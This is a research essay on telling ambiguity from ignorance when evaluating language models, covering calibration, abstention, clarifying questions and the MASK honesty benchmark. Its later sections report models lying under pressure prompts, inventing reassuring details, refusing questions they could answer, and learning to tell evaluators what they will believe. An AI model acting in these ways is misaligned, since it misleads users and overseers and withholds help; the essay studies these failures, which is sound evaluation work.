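CircleClar gives every reachable answer equal weight. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who ask where the World Cup will be want the country and 5 want the cities. A model that can answer both would ask all 100 what they meant, so 95 people would get an unnecessary question to save 5 from an unhelpful answer. Weighting each answer by how many people want it would avoid this, but it requires a source for the weights.

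Hou and colleagues in effect weight each reading by how often a model writes it, and that frequency may reflect what is common in text more than what people want to know. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) studied 49 names such as Apple, Jaguar and Amazon, each of which can mean a company or something else. The models' preferred meanings tended to be the ones with more Wikipedia views. When asked for Amazon's gender, the model Mixtral replied that Amazon is a company and has no gender, although the question only makes sense for the mythological figure.

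The right weights also depend on who is asking, since the local fan described by Cole and colleagues may well want the cities. An evaluator who uses weights should therefore say whose questions the weights are meant to represent.

### Changes that come with the rewrite

A rewrite can satisfy all three conditions and still give away the answer. "Which star of Lost in Translation voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has one answer, Scarlett Johansson, who is also a correct answer to the original question. A model could answer it without knowing anything about the film's cast. The risk is greatest when the writer of the clarification can see the correct answer, as in the rewriting experiment on four benchmarks. CircleClar's prompt also shows the candidate answer, with an instruction not to include it in the question, but that doesn't rule out a hint like this one.

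Clarified questions can also be harder than ordinary clear ones. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 425 unambiguous AmbigQA questions and 2,460 clarified versions of ambiguous ones. GPT-4.1 answered 68.7% of the unambiguous questions correctly but only 55.0% of the clarified ones, and the other nine models also did worse on the clarified questions, by about 6 to 15 points. Many clarified questions ask about obscure readings. An AmbigQA question about the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" has one clarified version about the recording and another about the tour. Each clarified version also counts once, so questions with many readings have more weight in the average.

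Confidence may drop after a rewrite because the new question asks for a less familiar fact. An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing models on the same clarified question. They also shouldn't assume that clarified questions are as difficult as naturally clear ones.

The model may also ignore the clarification. Sedova and colleagues tested six models, all of which could describe both meanings of each name. When a request stated the meaning, as in "the founding year of company Apple", the models followed it 99.0% of the time if it was their preferred meaning and 85.1% if it wasn't. For example, when asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation.

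Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but Baan and colleagues found signs of the same problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash. On clarified questions, 68.7% of its answers were right for the specified reading and 74.2% for at least one listed reading. So about 5.5% were right only for a reading the clarification was supposed to exclude. An evaluator who assumed the clarification had worked would record these answers as ignorance.

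### Different readings with the same answer

AmbigQA has six rewrites of "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?" Four are about writing or producing the song, with the answer Jim Steinman, and two are about the original recording, with the answer Bonnie Tyler. Tang and colleagues merge the six into two. This is harmless if the evaluator only needs to mark the answer.

It matters more if the evaluator wants to know how the model interpreted the question. "Did the Packers beat the Bears?" could refer to any of their games, but the only answers are "yes" and "no", so the equivalence condition leaves at most two groups. Two models could both answer "yes" based on games from different seasons, and the difference would show only if someone asked for the score.

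Tang and colleagues are stricter about database queries. Two queries with different meanings may return the same rows today and different rows after an update, so they instruct the judging model not to accept "accidental result equality." An evaluator who compares a model's answers to different versions of a question needs similar care, because two answers can agree by coincidence.

### Questions that assume something false

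A presupposition is something a question takes for granted without stating it. "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" presupposes that power plants store current, which they don't. Changing "power plants" to "nuclear power plants" makes the question more specific but leaves the mistake in place. Clarification can't lead to a right answer because none exists, so CircleClar's rule would recommend abstaining. The helpful reply is to correct the mistake.

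The power plant question comes from *CREPE*, a data set in which Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) examined questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They found false presuppositions in 25% of these questions, but estimate that fewer than 5% of those in Natural Questions have any, probably because its creators filtered it heavily. AmbigQA comes from Natural Questions, so methods developed on it have had little exposure to false presuppositions.

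The line between a false presupposition and an ambiguity isn't always clear. "Who is the girl in ZZ Top's 'Legs' video?" suggests that there is only one, but AmbigQA-HQ lists four women and distinguishes them by descriptions such as "girl wearing red". A model could reasonably ask which woman the user means or point out that there are several.

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found false presuppositions in about 13% of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations. They also found that automatic methods that were good at catching false presuppositions tended to reject true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked presuppositions in simple artificial questions without outside sources, it correctly judged 92.3% of the false ones and 74.0% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it accepted only 32.8% of the true ones.

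Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions, each with one presupposition, and 130 of those presuppositions are false. At the rates for the artificial questions, the model would flag 120 of the 130 false presuppositions and 226 of the 870 true ones, so people would have to check the flagged questions before the evaluator removed any.

### When ignorance makes a question unambiguous

If ambiguity is defined by what a model knows, a question isn't ambiguous for a model that knows only one of its readings. The Jungle Book question isn't ambiguous for the model that knows only one film, but it would become ambiguous if that model learned the 1967 cast. This is awkward for an evaluator trying to separate ambiguity from ignorance. The "perceived ambiguity" of Kim and colleagues has the same consequence.

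Tang and colleagues accept this because they want to decide how a particular model should respond. They argue that a model with only one reachable answer has no alternative interpretation to act on. That is convincing for a model that has never heard of the 1967 film, but a model may know that the film exists without knowing who was in it. It could answer that Johansson voiced the snake in the 2016 film and that it doesn't know the earlier cast.

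Under the rule, this model should just answer. Tang and colleagues put the rule into a prompt that told the model to answer "even if the question has other plausible readings", provided it couldn't give a different answer for any of them. A user who meant the cartoon would then get the wrong name with no warning. The researchers say their measure is limited when a model recognises a reading but can't answer it, and they suggest that future work separate recognition from the ability to answer.

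The model-dependent definition is right for predicting whether a user's clarification would help a given model, or for choosing examples to train it on. It also helps explain why a model's answers vary. If a model can reach only one right answer, the variation can't come from switching between two right answers.

A definition of ambiguity that depends on what the model knows is wrong for checking a test set or comparing models. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are ambiguous, and a strong model can reach two or more answers to 40 of them while a weak model can do so for only 10. If the evaluator removes the questions that are ambiguous for each model, the strong model is scored on 60 questions and the weak one on 90, so their scores aren't comparable. The definition is also wrong for judging whether users got what they wanted, since a user's intention doesn't depend on what the model knows.

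An evaluator can avoid the circularity by having people list the question's readings before any model is tested, then asking every model a clarified question for each reading. The number of different right answers measures the question's ambiguity, and the clarified questions that a model gets wrong are evidence of its ignorance. The Jungle Book question would have two right answers no matter which model was tested, and the one-film model would miss one of them.

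### If every question is somewhat ambiguous

This remedy requires people to agree on a list, which they may not be able to do if, as Cole and colleagues hold, all queries are somewhat ambiguous. People seldom leave out details on purpose. They think they have said enough, and in a conversation the other person can ask for anything missing. That isn't possible when a query is taken out of its context, so Cole and colleagues propose that ambiguity depends on both the query and whoever interprets it.

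Their view makes ambiguity relative in a different way from model ambiguity. A local fan and a foreign visitor may know the same facts about the World Cup and still interpret the question differently because they want the information for different purposes.

If they are right, no clarified question strictly meets the uniqueness condition. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film The Jungle Book?" leaves open whether the asker means the original English cast or a dubbed version. Whether a clarified question has one answer depends on which distinctions someone has decided to count.

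Models differ widely in how readily they classify a question as ambiguous. In Su and Cardie's tests, GPT-4.1 classified 52% of the clarified questions as ambiguous, while GPT-4 classified 6% that way. The figures for AmbigQA's unambiguous questions were almost identical, at 52% and 6%, so the gap between the models seems to reflect their thresholds more than any fault in the rewrites.

An evaluator can still measure a lot with a stated list of readings, even an incomplete one. Cole and colleagues prompted the model PaLM to write an interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering it. Loose scoring counted an answer as right if it fitted any listed reading, while strict scoring required it to fit the listed reading closest to the model's interpretation. Accuracy fell from 44.8% under loose scoring to 41.9% under strict scoring on AmbigQA, and from 35.7% to 29.1% on another set, where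 the answers depended on the date. Under both scoring rules, agreement among repeated answers was the best of three measures at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

An evaluator can measure how much adding "2016" to a question changes a model's answers without deciding whether the original was ambiguous. A survey could count how many people in a particular group mean each film. But the share of ambiguous questions in a test set depends on which distinctions the evaluator counts, so an evaluator who reports that share should publish the rule they used.

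## Scoring answers, refusals and requests for clarification

An evaluator's list of accepted readings also determines which answers count as correct, so the same model can look well calibrated or badly overconfident depending on the list. Suppose a test set has 60 clear questions and 40 with two readings, and the answer key gives one answer to each. A model always states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time under the reading it takes, but it takes the key's reading of an ambiguous question only half the time.

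The model gets 57 of the clear questions right but 19 of the ambiguous ones (40 × 0.5 × 0.95). Its accuracy is 76%, so it looks overconfident by 19 points. If the evaluator accepts the right answer to either reading, the model gets 57 + 38 = 95 questions right, and its accuracy matches its confidence.

For any model whose confidence matches its accuracy within a reading,

apparent overconfidence = s × (1 − k) × a,

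where s is the share of ambiguous questions, k is how often the model takes the key's reading, and a is its accuracy within a reading. A key that follows the most popular readings does less damage. If the model took the key's reading 90% of the time, the gap would be 3.8 points. The effect can be large in practice, as in Baan and colleagues' test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on AmbigQA, where the choice of key moved accuracy by 16.5 points.

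Lowering every confidence to 76% would make average confidence match average accuracy, but the model would then be 19 points underconfident on the clear questions and still 28.5 points overconfident on the ambiguous ones. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this mistake by showing that the original gap is zero for clear questions and 47.5 points for ambiguous ones.

The single-answer key can still be fair if it records what each asker meant. In that case, someone who relies on the model's stated 95% confidence gets the information they wanted less than half the time on ambiguous questions. The 95% is accurate as the probability that the answer is correct under the model's reading of the question, but much too high as the probability that it is what the asker wanted. An evaluator should decide which probability to test and word the request for confidence to match.

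### Accepting any reading flatters a guesser

The more generous key has its own fault, which the two Jungle Book models make plain.

| How the evaluator scores the question | Model that knows both casts | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Only "Johansson" counts | 50% | 50% |
| Either name counts | 100% | 100% |
| Each film gets its own question | 100% | 50% |

Neither key separates the models. Accepting either name just gives the guesser full marks, and the reward for guessing grows with the number of readings. In Su and Cardie's sample of AmbigQA, ambiguous questions had 4.3 clarified versions on average. If a model picks at random from ten plausible names and four of them fit some reading, it scores 40% instead of 10%. (The real advantage is usually smaller, because several versions can share an answer.)

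Asking about each film separately requires extra questions. A safeguard that needs fewer questions is to have the model state its reading before it answers, and to mark the answer against that reading. If the guesser writes "the 2016 film" and then says "Holloway", the answer would now be marked wrong.

### The key changes which measure looks best calibrated

Cole and colleagues marked the answers of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, both loosely, against any listed reading, and strictly, against the reading PaLM had stated. They tested how well each confidence measure ranked right answers above wrong ones, using ROC-AUC, the probability that a random right answer gets a higher value than a random wrong one. For calibration error, they sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. These are the AmbigQA results:

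| Measure | ROC-AUC, loose | ROC-AUC, strict | Calibration error, loose | Calibration error, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's main answer | 0.821 | 0.812 | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| Few different answers among the samples | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| Answer probability | 0.731 | 0.724 | 0.316 | 0.287 |

On unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, answer probability scored slightly higher than agreement, at 0.843 to 0.830. So ambiguity seems to hurt answer probability much more than it hurts agreement. Part of the drop may be due to length rather than ambiguity, since PaLM wrote out its interpretation before answering, and longer text has a lower probability.

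Changing only the marking rule can make one measure better calibrated and another worse. Strict scoring lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and the calibration error for answer probability fell by the same amount, 0.029. This would happen if answer probability had been too low in every group, so that marking more answers wrong brought accuracy down towards it. The calibration error for agreement rose by 0.027, so agreement must mostly have been too high.

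Using agreement instead of answer probability to measure confidence let Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, answer more questions at the same accuracy. When it answered only the questions it was most confident about and had to get 80% of them right, it could answer 52.9% of AmbigQA using agreement but 27.3% using answer probability.

These are old results from one family of models, and they don't all hold elsewhere. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' 2026 tests, which also counted any listed answer as correct, semantic entropy was clearly worse at predicting errors on AmbigQA than on TriviaQA.

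### Predicting a right answer is a different task from detecting ignorance

An ROC-AUC of 0.821 seems to contradict Tomov and colleagues, who found similar measures close to chance on questions with several right answers. But Cole and colleagues predicted whether the model's main answer was right, while Tomov and colleagues predicted how far its whole answer distribution was from the true one. Three possible models show the difference on "Name one princess in Frozen", with Tomov and colleagues' Wikipedia frequencies as the true distribution:

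| The model's answers | Agreement | Main answer | Epistemic uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 0.67 | Right | 0 |
| Always Elsa | 1.00 | Right | 0.87 |
| Ten wrong names, 10% each | 0.10 | Wrong | About 4.0 |

Agreement ranks both right answers above the wrong one, so it predicts correctness perfectly here. It also ranks the model that always answers "Elsa" as more certain than the first model, which is the wrong order if the aim is to measure distance from the true distribution. If most questions in a test set resemble the first two rows, agreement could predict errors well and still be useless for detecting ignorance measured this way.

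The same distinction explains the results in *MAQA*, where Yang, Yoo and Lee asked five models for complete lists, such as all the judges in the first season of a talent show. They drew five replies per question from each model and measured how often the replies agreed. On factual questions, agreement had an average ROC-AUC of 0.810 with single answers and 0.788 with lists. Stated confidence scored 0.652 and 0.619, respectively.

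Asking for a list removes much of the problem that Tomov and colleagues studied. A model that knows all three judges can name all three every time, so its replies agree. When they reworded the questions to ask for one item, the same knowledge could produce three different replies. The main measure of correctness in *MAQA* was the share of the model's answers that were right, which doesn't penalise omissions. A model that names two of the judges and nobody else gets full marks, although it may not know the third.

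Yang, Yoo and Lee also tested Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, where agreement scored 0.823 on questions with one listed answer and 0.825 on those with several. They attribute the small difference to models choosing one reading of a question and answering that. A model that keeps to one reading looks confident, and its answer is marked right if the key accepts that reading. If the key listed only one answer, some of these confident answers would be marked wrong, so the score would probably have been lower.

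Cole and colleagues' task is the relevant one for deciding whether to show a user an answer, but an evaluator can't rely on a good score on that task to find out what a model is missing.

### Whether "don't know" hides knowledge

So far we have considered only replies that answer the question. Survey researchers have debated for decades how to score people who decline to answer. Tests of political knowledge usually count correct answers, so "don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Mondak (1999), in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, found that the two responses behaved differently in statistical models and argued against combining them.

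One of Mondak's concerns was that personality affects who guesses. Suppose two people each know six answers on a ten-question test with four options per question. If one says "don't know" to the rest and the other guesses, the guesser gains one point on average and appears better informed. Mondak recommended that surveys stop offering "don't know" as an option, partly because cautious people might choose it despite having some knowledge.

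Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, tested for hidden knowledge by asking people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, and the guesses were no better than chance. Luskin and Bullock (2011) found no hidden knowledge either, in a randomised experiment with live interviews. Jessee (2015), in *“Don’t Know” Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, concluded from a statistical model that these responses reflect less knowledge than wrong answers do. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research in which roughly 3% of people who know an answer still choose "don't know".

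Luskin and Bullock's finding depends on who is answering. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, replicated it on two online survey platforms but not on Mechanical Turk, where "don't know" answers did conceal knowledge. They suggest that Mechanical Turk workers have learned to avoid mistakes because they often face attention checks and other quality controls.

That exception matters for language models because developers also train them on feedback about their answers. Training that penalizes errors could produce refusals like those of the Mechanical Turk workers, while training that rewards any answer could make refusals less common. The surveys therefore support recording refusals separately from wrong answers, but they don't show how often a particular model refuses questions it could answer correctly.

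The share of people who answer "don't know" can also indicate how confident the other respondents are. In *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021), that share explained about half the variation in respondents' average confidence across 161 survey questions. If a model refuses a question in four of ten runs, its other six answers may deserve some doubt too, although the survey result compares different people rather than repeated replies from one person.

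### Asking a model for its best guess

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the best-guess test to language models in *I-CALM*. They let a model answer or say "I don't know", then required a guess after every refusal. All their questions had verifiable answers, so they studied ignorance, not ambiguity.

When the prompt allowed "I don't know", GPT-5 mini answered 29% of PopQA questions and got 78% of those right, which is 22.6% of all the questions. Zong and colleagues report that these made up 46.8% of its total right answers after it was forced to guess on the questions it had refused. The total was therefore 48.3% of all questions, with 25.7 points coming from guesses. Since it had refused 71% of the questions, about 36% of its forced guesses were right. The same calculation gives about 31% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

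These refusals hid far more knowledge than the survey respondents' refusals did. PopQA questions have no list of options, so a blind guess would almost never be right, yet about a third of the models' guesses were. Because the rest were wrong, withholding the guesses could still be sensible.

Whether refusing was sensible depends on the penalty for errors. Zong and colleagues also tried a prompt that set the score at 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. This prompt also asked for a confidence score and included principles about honesty. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions. By the same calculation, about 20% of its forced guesses on the questions it refused were right, down from nearly twice that share under the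 earlier prompt.

Refusals also distort accuracy and calibration figures that cover only answered questions. GPT-5 mini got 53.3% of its answers wrong when it refused almost no questions, and 22.0% wrong when it was allowed to say "I don't know", but it answered far fewer questions in the second case. Evaluators should therefore report the share of questions answered next to the error rate.

If a model is forced to guess on an ambiguous question, the evaluator still can't tell from the answer key whether "Holloway" reflects ignorance or a different reading. The evaluator can add "2016" to the question before asking for the guess. If the model then reliably answers "Johansson", it probably refused because of the wording. If it still refuses or guesses wrongly, the original refusal was at least partly due to ignorance.

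### Models rarely asked what the question meant

For the Jungle Book question, asking which film the user means is a better response than refusing. Su and Cardie measured how often models ask for clarification by giving ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, in ordinary question-answering prompts. Another model labelled each reply as containing an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In a separate test, the ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous.

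Most models labeled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when prompted to judge them. When prompted to answer, they produced clarifying questions in at most about 5% of cases, with the Claude models at the top of that range. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

"Knowing" may be too generous, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4.1 labeled about 76% of the ambiguous questions and 52% of the clear ones as ambiguous. If it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for about 221 of the 425 clear questions, which most users would find tiresome. The judging prompt also mentions ambiguity, which an ordinary question doesn't. Still, the 24-percentage-point difference shows some ability to tell ambiguous questions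 from clear ones, and almost none of that ability appeared in the ordinary answers.

The study appeared in May 2026 but tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5. Some newer models behave differently, at least as agents. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and let agents question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Gemini models more often asked too little, in 31% of such trials. So language models don't inevitably ask few clarifying questions, and asking more isn't automatically better.

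### When one label covers every kind of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles 20 data sets with over 35,000 questions and tests 20 models on them. Some questions have unknown answers, false premises or missing details. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

Making models larger had almost no effect on how often they abstained when they should. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave definite answers, sometimes after inventing a detail missing from the question. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

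The scoring counts "I don't know", a caveat, a partial answer and a clarifying question all as abstention. This suits a study of whether models avoid unsupported answers, but it discards the information most useful for separating ambiguity from ignorance. "I don't know who voiced the snake" and "Which film do you mean?" get the same score, though only the second shows that the question doesn't specify the film.

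A language model applied the label and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. If it mislabels abstentions and other responses at the same rate, a model that abstains on 90% of the questions where it should would appear to abstain on about 80% of them. This would make differences between models look smaller than they are.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, also found that reasoning-trained versions of models were worse at abstaining than the ordinary versions, even with a prompt warning that information might be missing. They tested open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, half on *AbstentionBench* questions and half on school mathematics problems, some of which lacked a necessary quantity. The reasoning versions typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning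 but continued to reason. Additional training that penalised this extra reasoning improved abstention by 14.7% on average.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that people abstained more accurately than the reasoning models. The people had an easier task, though, because they saw examples of unanswerable questions and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to raise the problem in their own words.

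Underspecified questions were hard for larger models too. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports on a competition in which models answered questions during a conversation. The large models scored 0.750 to 0.779 on answerable questions, but all but one model scored below 0.374 on the 78 underspecified ones. The competition's organisers had found that models tended to settle on one plausible reading, even when the prompt told them to ask for missing details.

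### Following up a clarifying question

A request for clarification is useful only if the model can use the reply. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 423 conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time. A probe on the model's activations estimated whether enough information had arrived. If not, the model had to ask a question, and a simulated user replied with one of the missing details.

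Between 74% and 88% of the probe's requests for clarification came when information was missing, compared with 54–58% for requests made at random. But across four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using the probe didn't reliably improve the final answers over letting the models respond normally. Perfect timing would have raised the success rate by at most another 0.08. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is how models use a clarification once they have it.

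The quality of the question matters as well. Among the trials in *LHAW* where agents asked questions, they asked too little in 26% overall and in 48% of those where the task failed. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference. An evaluator who gives credit for any question will reward requests that don't help the user.

### Keeping the outcomes apart

The opening test set can also be used to compare four imaginary models. Model A, from the opening example, may take either reading of an ambiguous question. Model B always takes the answer key's reading but has less knowledge than A. Models C and D are both right on 95% of the clear questions. On the ambiguous ones, C always responds with a clarifying question and D always refuses to answer.

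| Model | Keyed answer | Other valid reading | Wrong answer | Request for clarification | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 76 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 57 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 57 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 40 |

A single accuracy figure makes A and B look equal and C and D look much worse. If only answered questions count, C and D both score 95%. Counting every non-answer as an abstention makes C and D look identical, even though C has identified the problem and D may lack the knowledge to answer.

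The scheme below separates these outcomes and adds a category for replies that cover both readings. The example uses the Jungle Book question. Its answer key lists Johansson, and a separate list of readings includes Holloway for 1967.

| Reply | Record as | Follow-up | Use in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scarlett Johansson" | Keyed answer | Ask about the 2016 film several times, to catch lucky guesses | Right |
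| "Sterling Holloway" | Other valid reading | Ask about the 1967 film several times | Wrong against the key, right against the full list; report both figures |
| "Holloway in 1967, Johansson in 2016" | Both readings answered | Check each name against its film | Right only if both names are |
| A name that fits neither film | Wrong answer | Ask about each film separately, in case the model misread the question | Wrong |
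| "Which film do you mean?" | Request for clarification | Name a film and mark the next answer | Leave out the request; score the next answer separately |
| "I don't know" | Refusal | Name a film, then require a best guess | Leave out; report the refusal rate |

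## Testing honesty when the question can be read in several ways

An honesty test has two questions about the same fact, a neutral one to find out what the model believes and one that gives it a reason to say something untrue. Conflicting replies count as a lie. A model that sincerely repeats a myth is wrong but honest.

An honest model can fail an honesty test because a question is ambiguous. Suppose a model knows the casts of both the 1967 and 2016 Jungle Book films. A tester asks it who voiced the snake, and it answers Holloway. The tester then tells it to act as a publicist for the 2016 film and asks again, and it answers Johansson. Both answers are true, but the test records a lie because the role changed which film the question was about.

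### How MASK finds a belief

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind with 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept. MASK measures only whether the statement differs from the belief, and relies on realistic scenarios to establish the intent, such as a request for a press statement that would mislead its readers.

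Each example centres on a proposition with a blank to fill, either with a number (the US poverty rate in 2020) or with yes or no (whether that rate was above 5%). The test then has four steps:

1. The model answers a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it an incentive to misstate the proposition.
2. With no role to play, the model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions it also answers two indirect questions about related details.
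3. Another language model reads each reply and works out how it fills the blank.
4. A program compares the pressured reply with the neutral ones.

If the neutral replies are inconsistent or show no knowledge, MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count the example as a lie. It also doesn't count evasive replies to the pressure prompt as lies. One of the six types of example has no belief questions because the prompt states the relevant fact.

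Here are the results for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasion, refusal or no belief | Lie in at least one of ten runs | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

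The main honesty score is 100 minus the lie rate. By that measure, the tiny Llama 3.2 1B was the most honest model tested, although it gave an honest answer in only 13.9% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but lower honesty scores (the rank correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60). The negative correlation is partly explained by small models lacking a stable belief more often. When Ren and colleagues left out the "no belief" examples, it weakened but stayed negative.

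*Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public examples on twelve newer models. Kimi-K2.5 scored 58 for honesty, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored 55, and GPT-5 scored higher than both.

### What the consistency check removes

A model that switches between two readings of a neutral question will often contradict itself, and MASK will then record "no belief". This removes some ambiguous examples, but it gives them the same label as examples where the model is guessing, so we can't treat the "no belief" rate as a measure of ignorance.

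How many ambiguous examples get through can be worked out under some simple assumptions. Suppose a question has two readings with different answers, the model answers truthfully on whichever reading it takes, and it chooses a reading afresh each time. Let r be the chance that it takes the first reading when asked neutrally, and p the chance that it does so under the pressure prompt. Three neutral answers agree with probability r³ + (1 − r)³. The test then records a false lie with probability

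r³(1 − p) + (1 − r)³p.

| First reading, neutral question | First reading, pressure prompt | Passes the check | Recorded as a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 7.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 73% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the pressure prompt doesn't change how the model reads the question (r = p), false lies cannot exceed 12.5% of the ambiguous examples. The two extra questions for yes-or-no propositions lower this limit. If they are just as ambiguous as the others, the figure for an even split drops to about 3%.

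The check can't help with the last row, where the model always reads the question one way when asked neutrally and another way under pressure. Repeating the neutral question more times would only make the belief look firmer. Such cases may not be rare among ambiguous questions, since models tend to stick to one reading.

The ten-run measure in the second-to-last table is more likely to count a different reading of the question as a lie, because it counts a model as lying if even one run is scored as a lie. If the model always reads the question one way under the neutral prompt but reads it the other way 10% of the time under the pressure prompt, a single run will wrongly record a lie 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten runs will do so is 65%.

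### When the pressure prompt changes the reading

MASK has some protection against this. A language model screened the pressure prompts for several qualities, including being complete and unambiguous, before anything else was generated. The lead authors later reviewed nearly every example by hand, so badly worded examples are probably uncommon.

But the screening came too early to compare the question in the pressure prompt with the neutral one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the proposition from the pressure prompt and then wrote the neutral questions from the proposition, so a detail that clarifies one question can be missing from the other. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reprints an example in which the model plays a customer service representative for Apple. The customer first asks, "Was Apple linked to forced labor?" This could be about whether anyone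 has alleged a link or whether one exists. The customer then narrows it to links found by "third party investigations". If a neutral question left out that phrase, a model could answer one question about allegations and the other about established facts.

A question about the US poverty rate is also ambiguous. MASK gives the 2020 figure as 11.4%, which is the official rate. The US Census Bureau also publishes a supplemental measure that accounts for taxes and benefits, which was about 9% for 2020. A model might give the official rate when asked neutrally and the supplemental one when drafting a speech for a politician who wants good news.

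Giving the lower figure isn't a lie under MASK's definition if the model believes both figures. It could still be deceptive if the model picked that figure because the audience would take it for the official one. Pressure can change which reading a speaker finds convenient, and a tester who excuses every mismatch that fits some reading will miss this kind of deception. Ren and colleagues deliberately limit MASK to explicit falsehoods, so it doesn't cover misleading but true statements anyway.

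The way the examples were collected may also favour ambiguous ones. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped build MASK, people wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against a list of models that included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The screening also required that a model give a deceptive response. A prompt that changes how the model reads the question produces an apparent lie without any dishonesty, so it passes this screening more easily. SimpleQA had the same weakness because it kept only questions that models got wrong.

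A mismatch can have innocent explanations other than a change of reading. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a MASK example in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a reassuring falsehood, surrounded by stage directions about its posture and gaze. It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. The prompt is ambiguous about whether the question is for the character or the model, and adding a date or a definition to the question wouldn't resolve that.

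A prompt can also change the belief itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept saying so under ordinary questioning, and they had trouble getting it to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed what the model believed about its identity. If so, the neutral question would have measured a belief the model no longer held.

The errors go in both directions. In another MASK example, a visitor asked whether a church's staff knew of any rodents in the building. The model admitted that they did, then made up reassuring details about where the animals were. MASK counted the reply as honest because it was truthful about the one proposition the test checks. Overall, Smith and colleagues found low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a language model that read the whole exchange.

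The best evidence that most of the replies MASK labels as lies are not misreadings comes from a follow-up experiment. Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role after each reply and asked it whether its statement was true. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases MASK had marked as honest or a lie. If the model had only read the question differently, we would expect it to say its statement was true. However, the follow-up could have brought back the neutral reading, and the model would then have called its statement false even if it was true under the reading it had used in its role.

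Some researchers don't think a mismatch is enough to show dishonesty. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) require evidence of an attempt to mislead, and exclude misread options and self-contradictions. This makes graders less likely to wrongly label a model dishonest when a question is ambiguous, but they have to infer intent from the text and may miss it when a model lies well.

### Four questions for an unsure agent

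Even when a question is clearly about a particular fact, the kind of answer expected may be unclear. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI system to report what it knows about things its developers can't check. They prove that rewarding answers an evaluator judges correct can't guarantee honesty, because the system may instead learn to say what the evaluator would believe, which can earn the same rewards as honesty throughout training.

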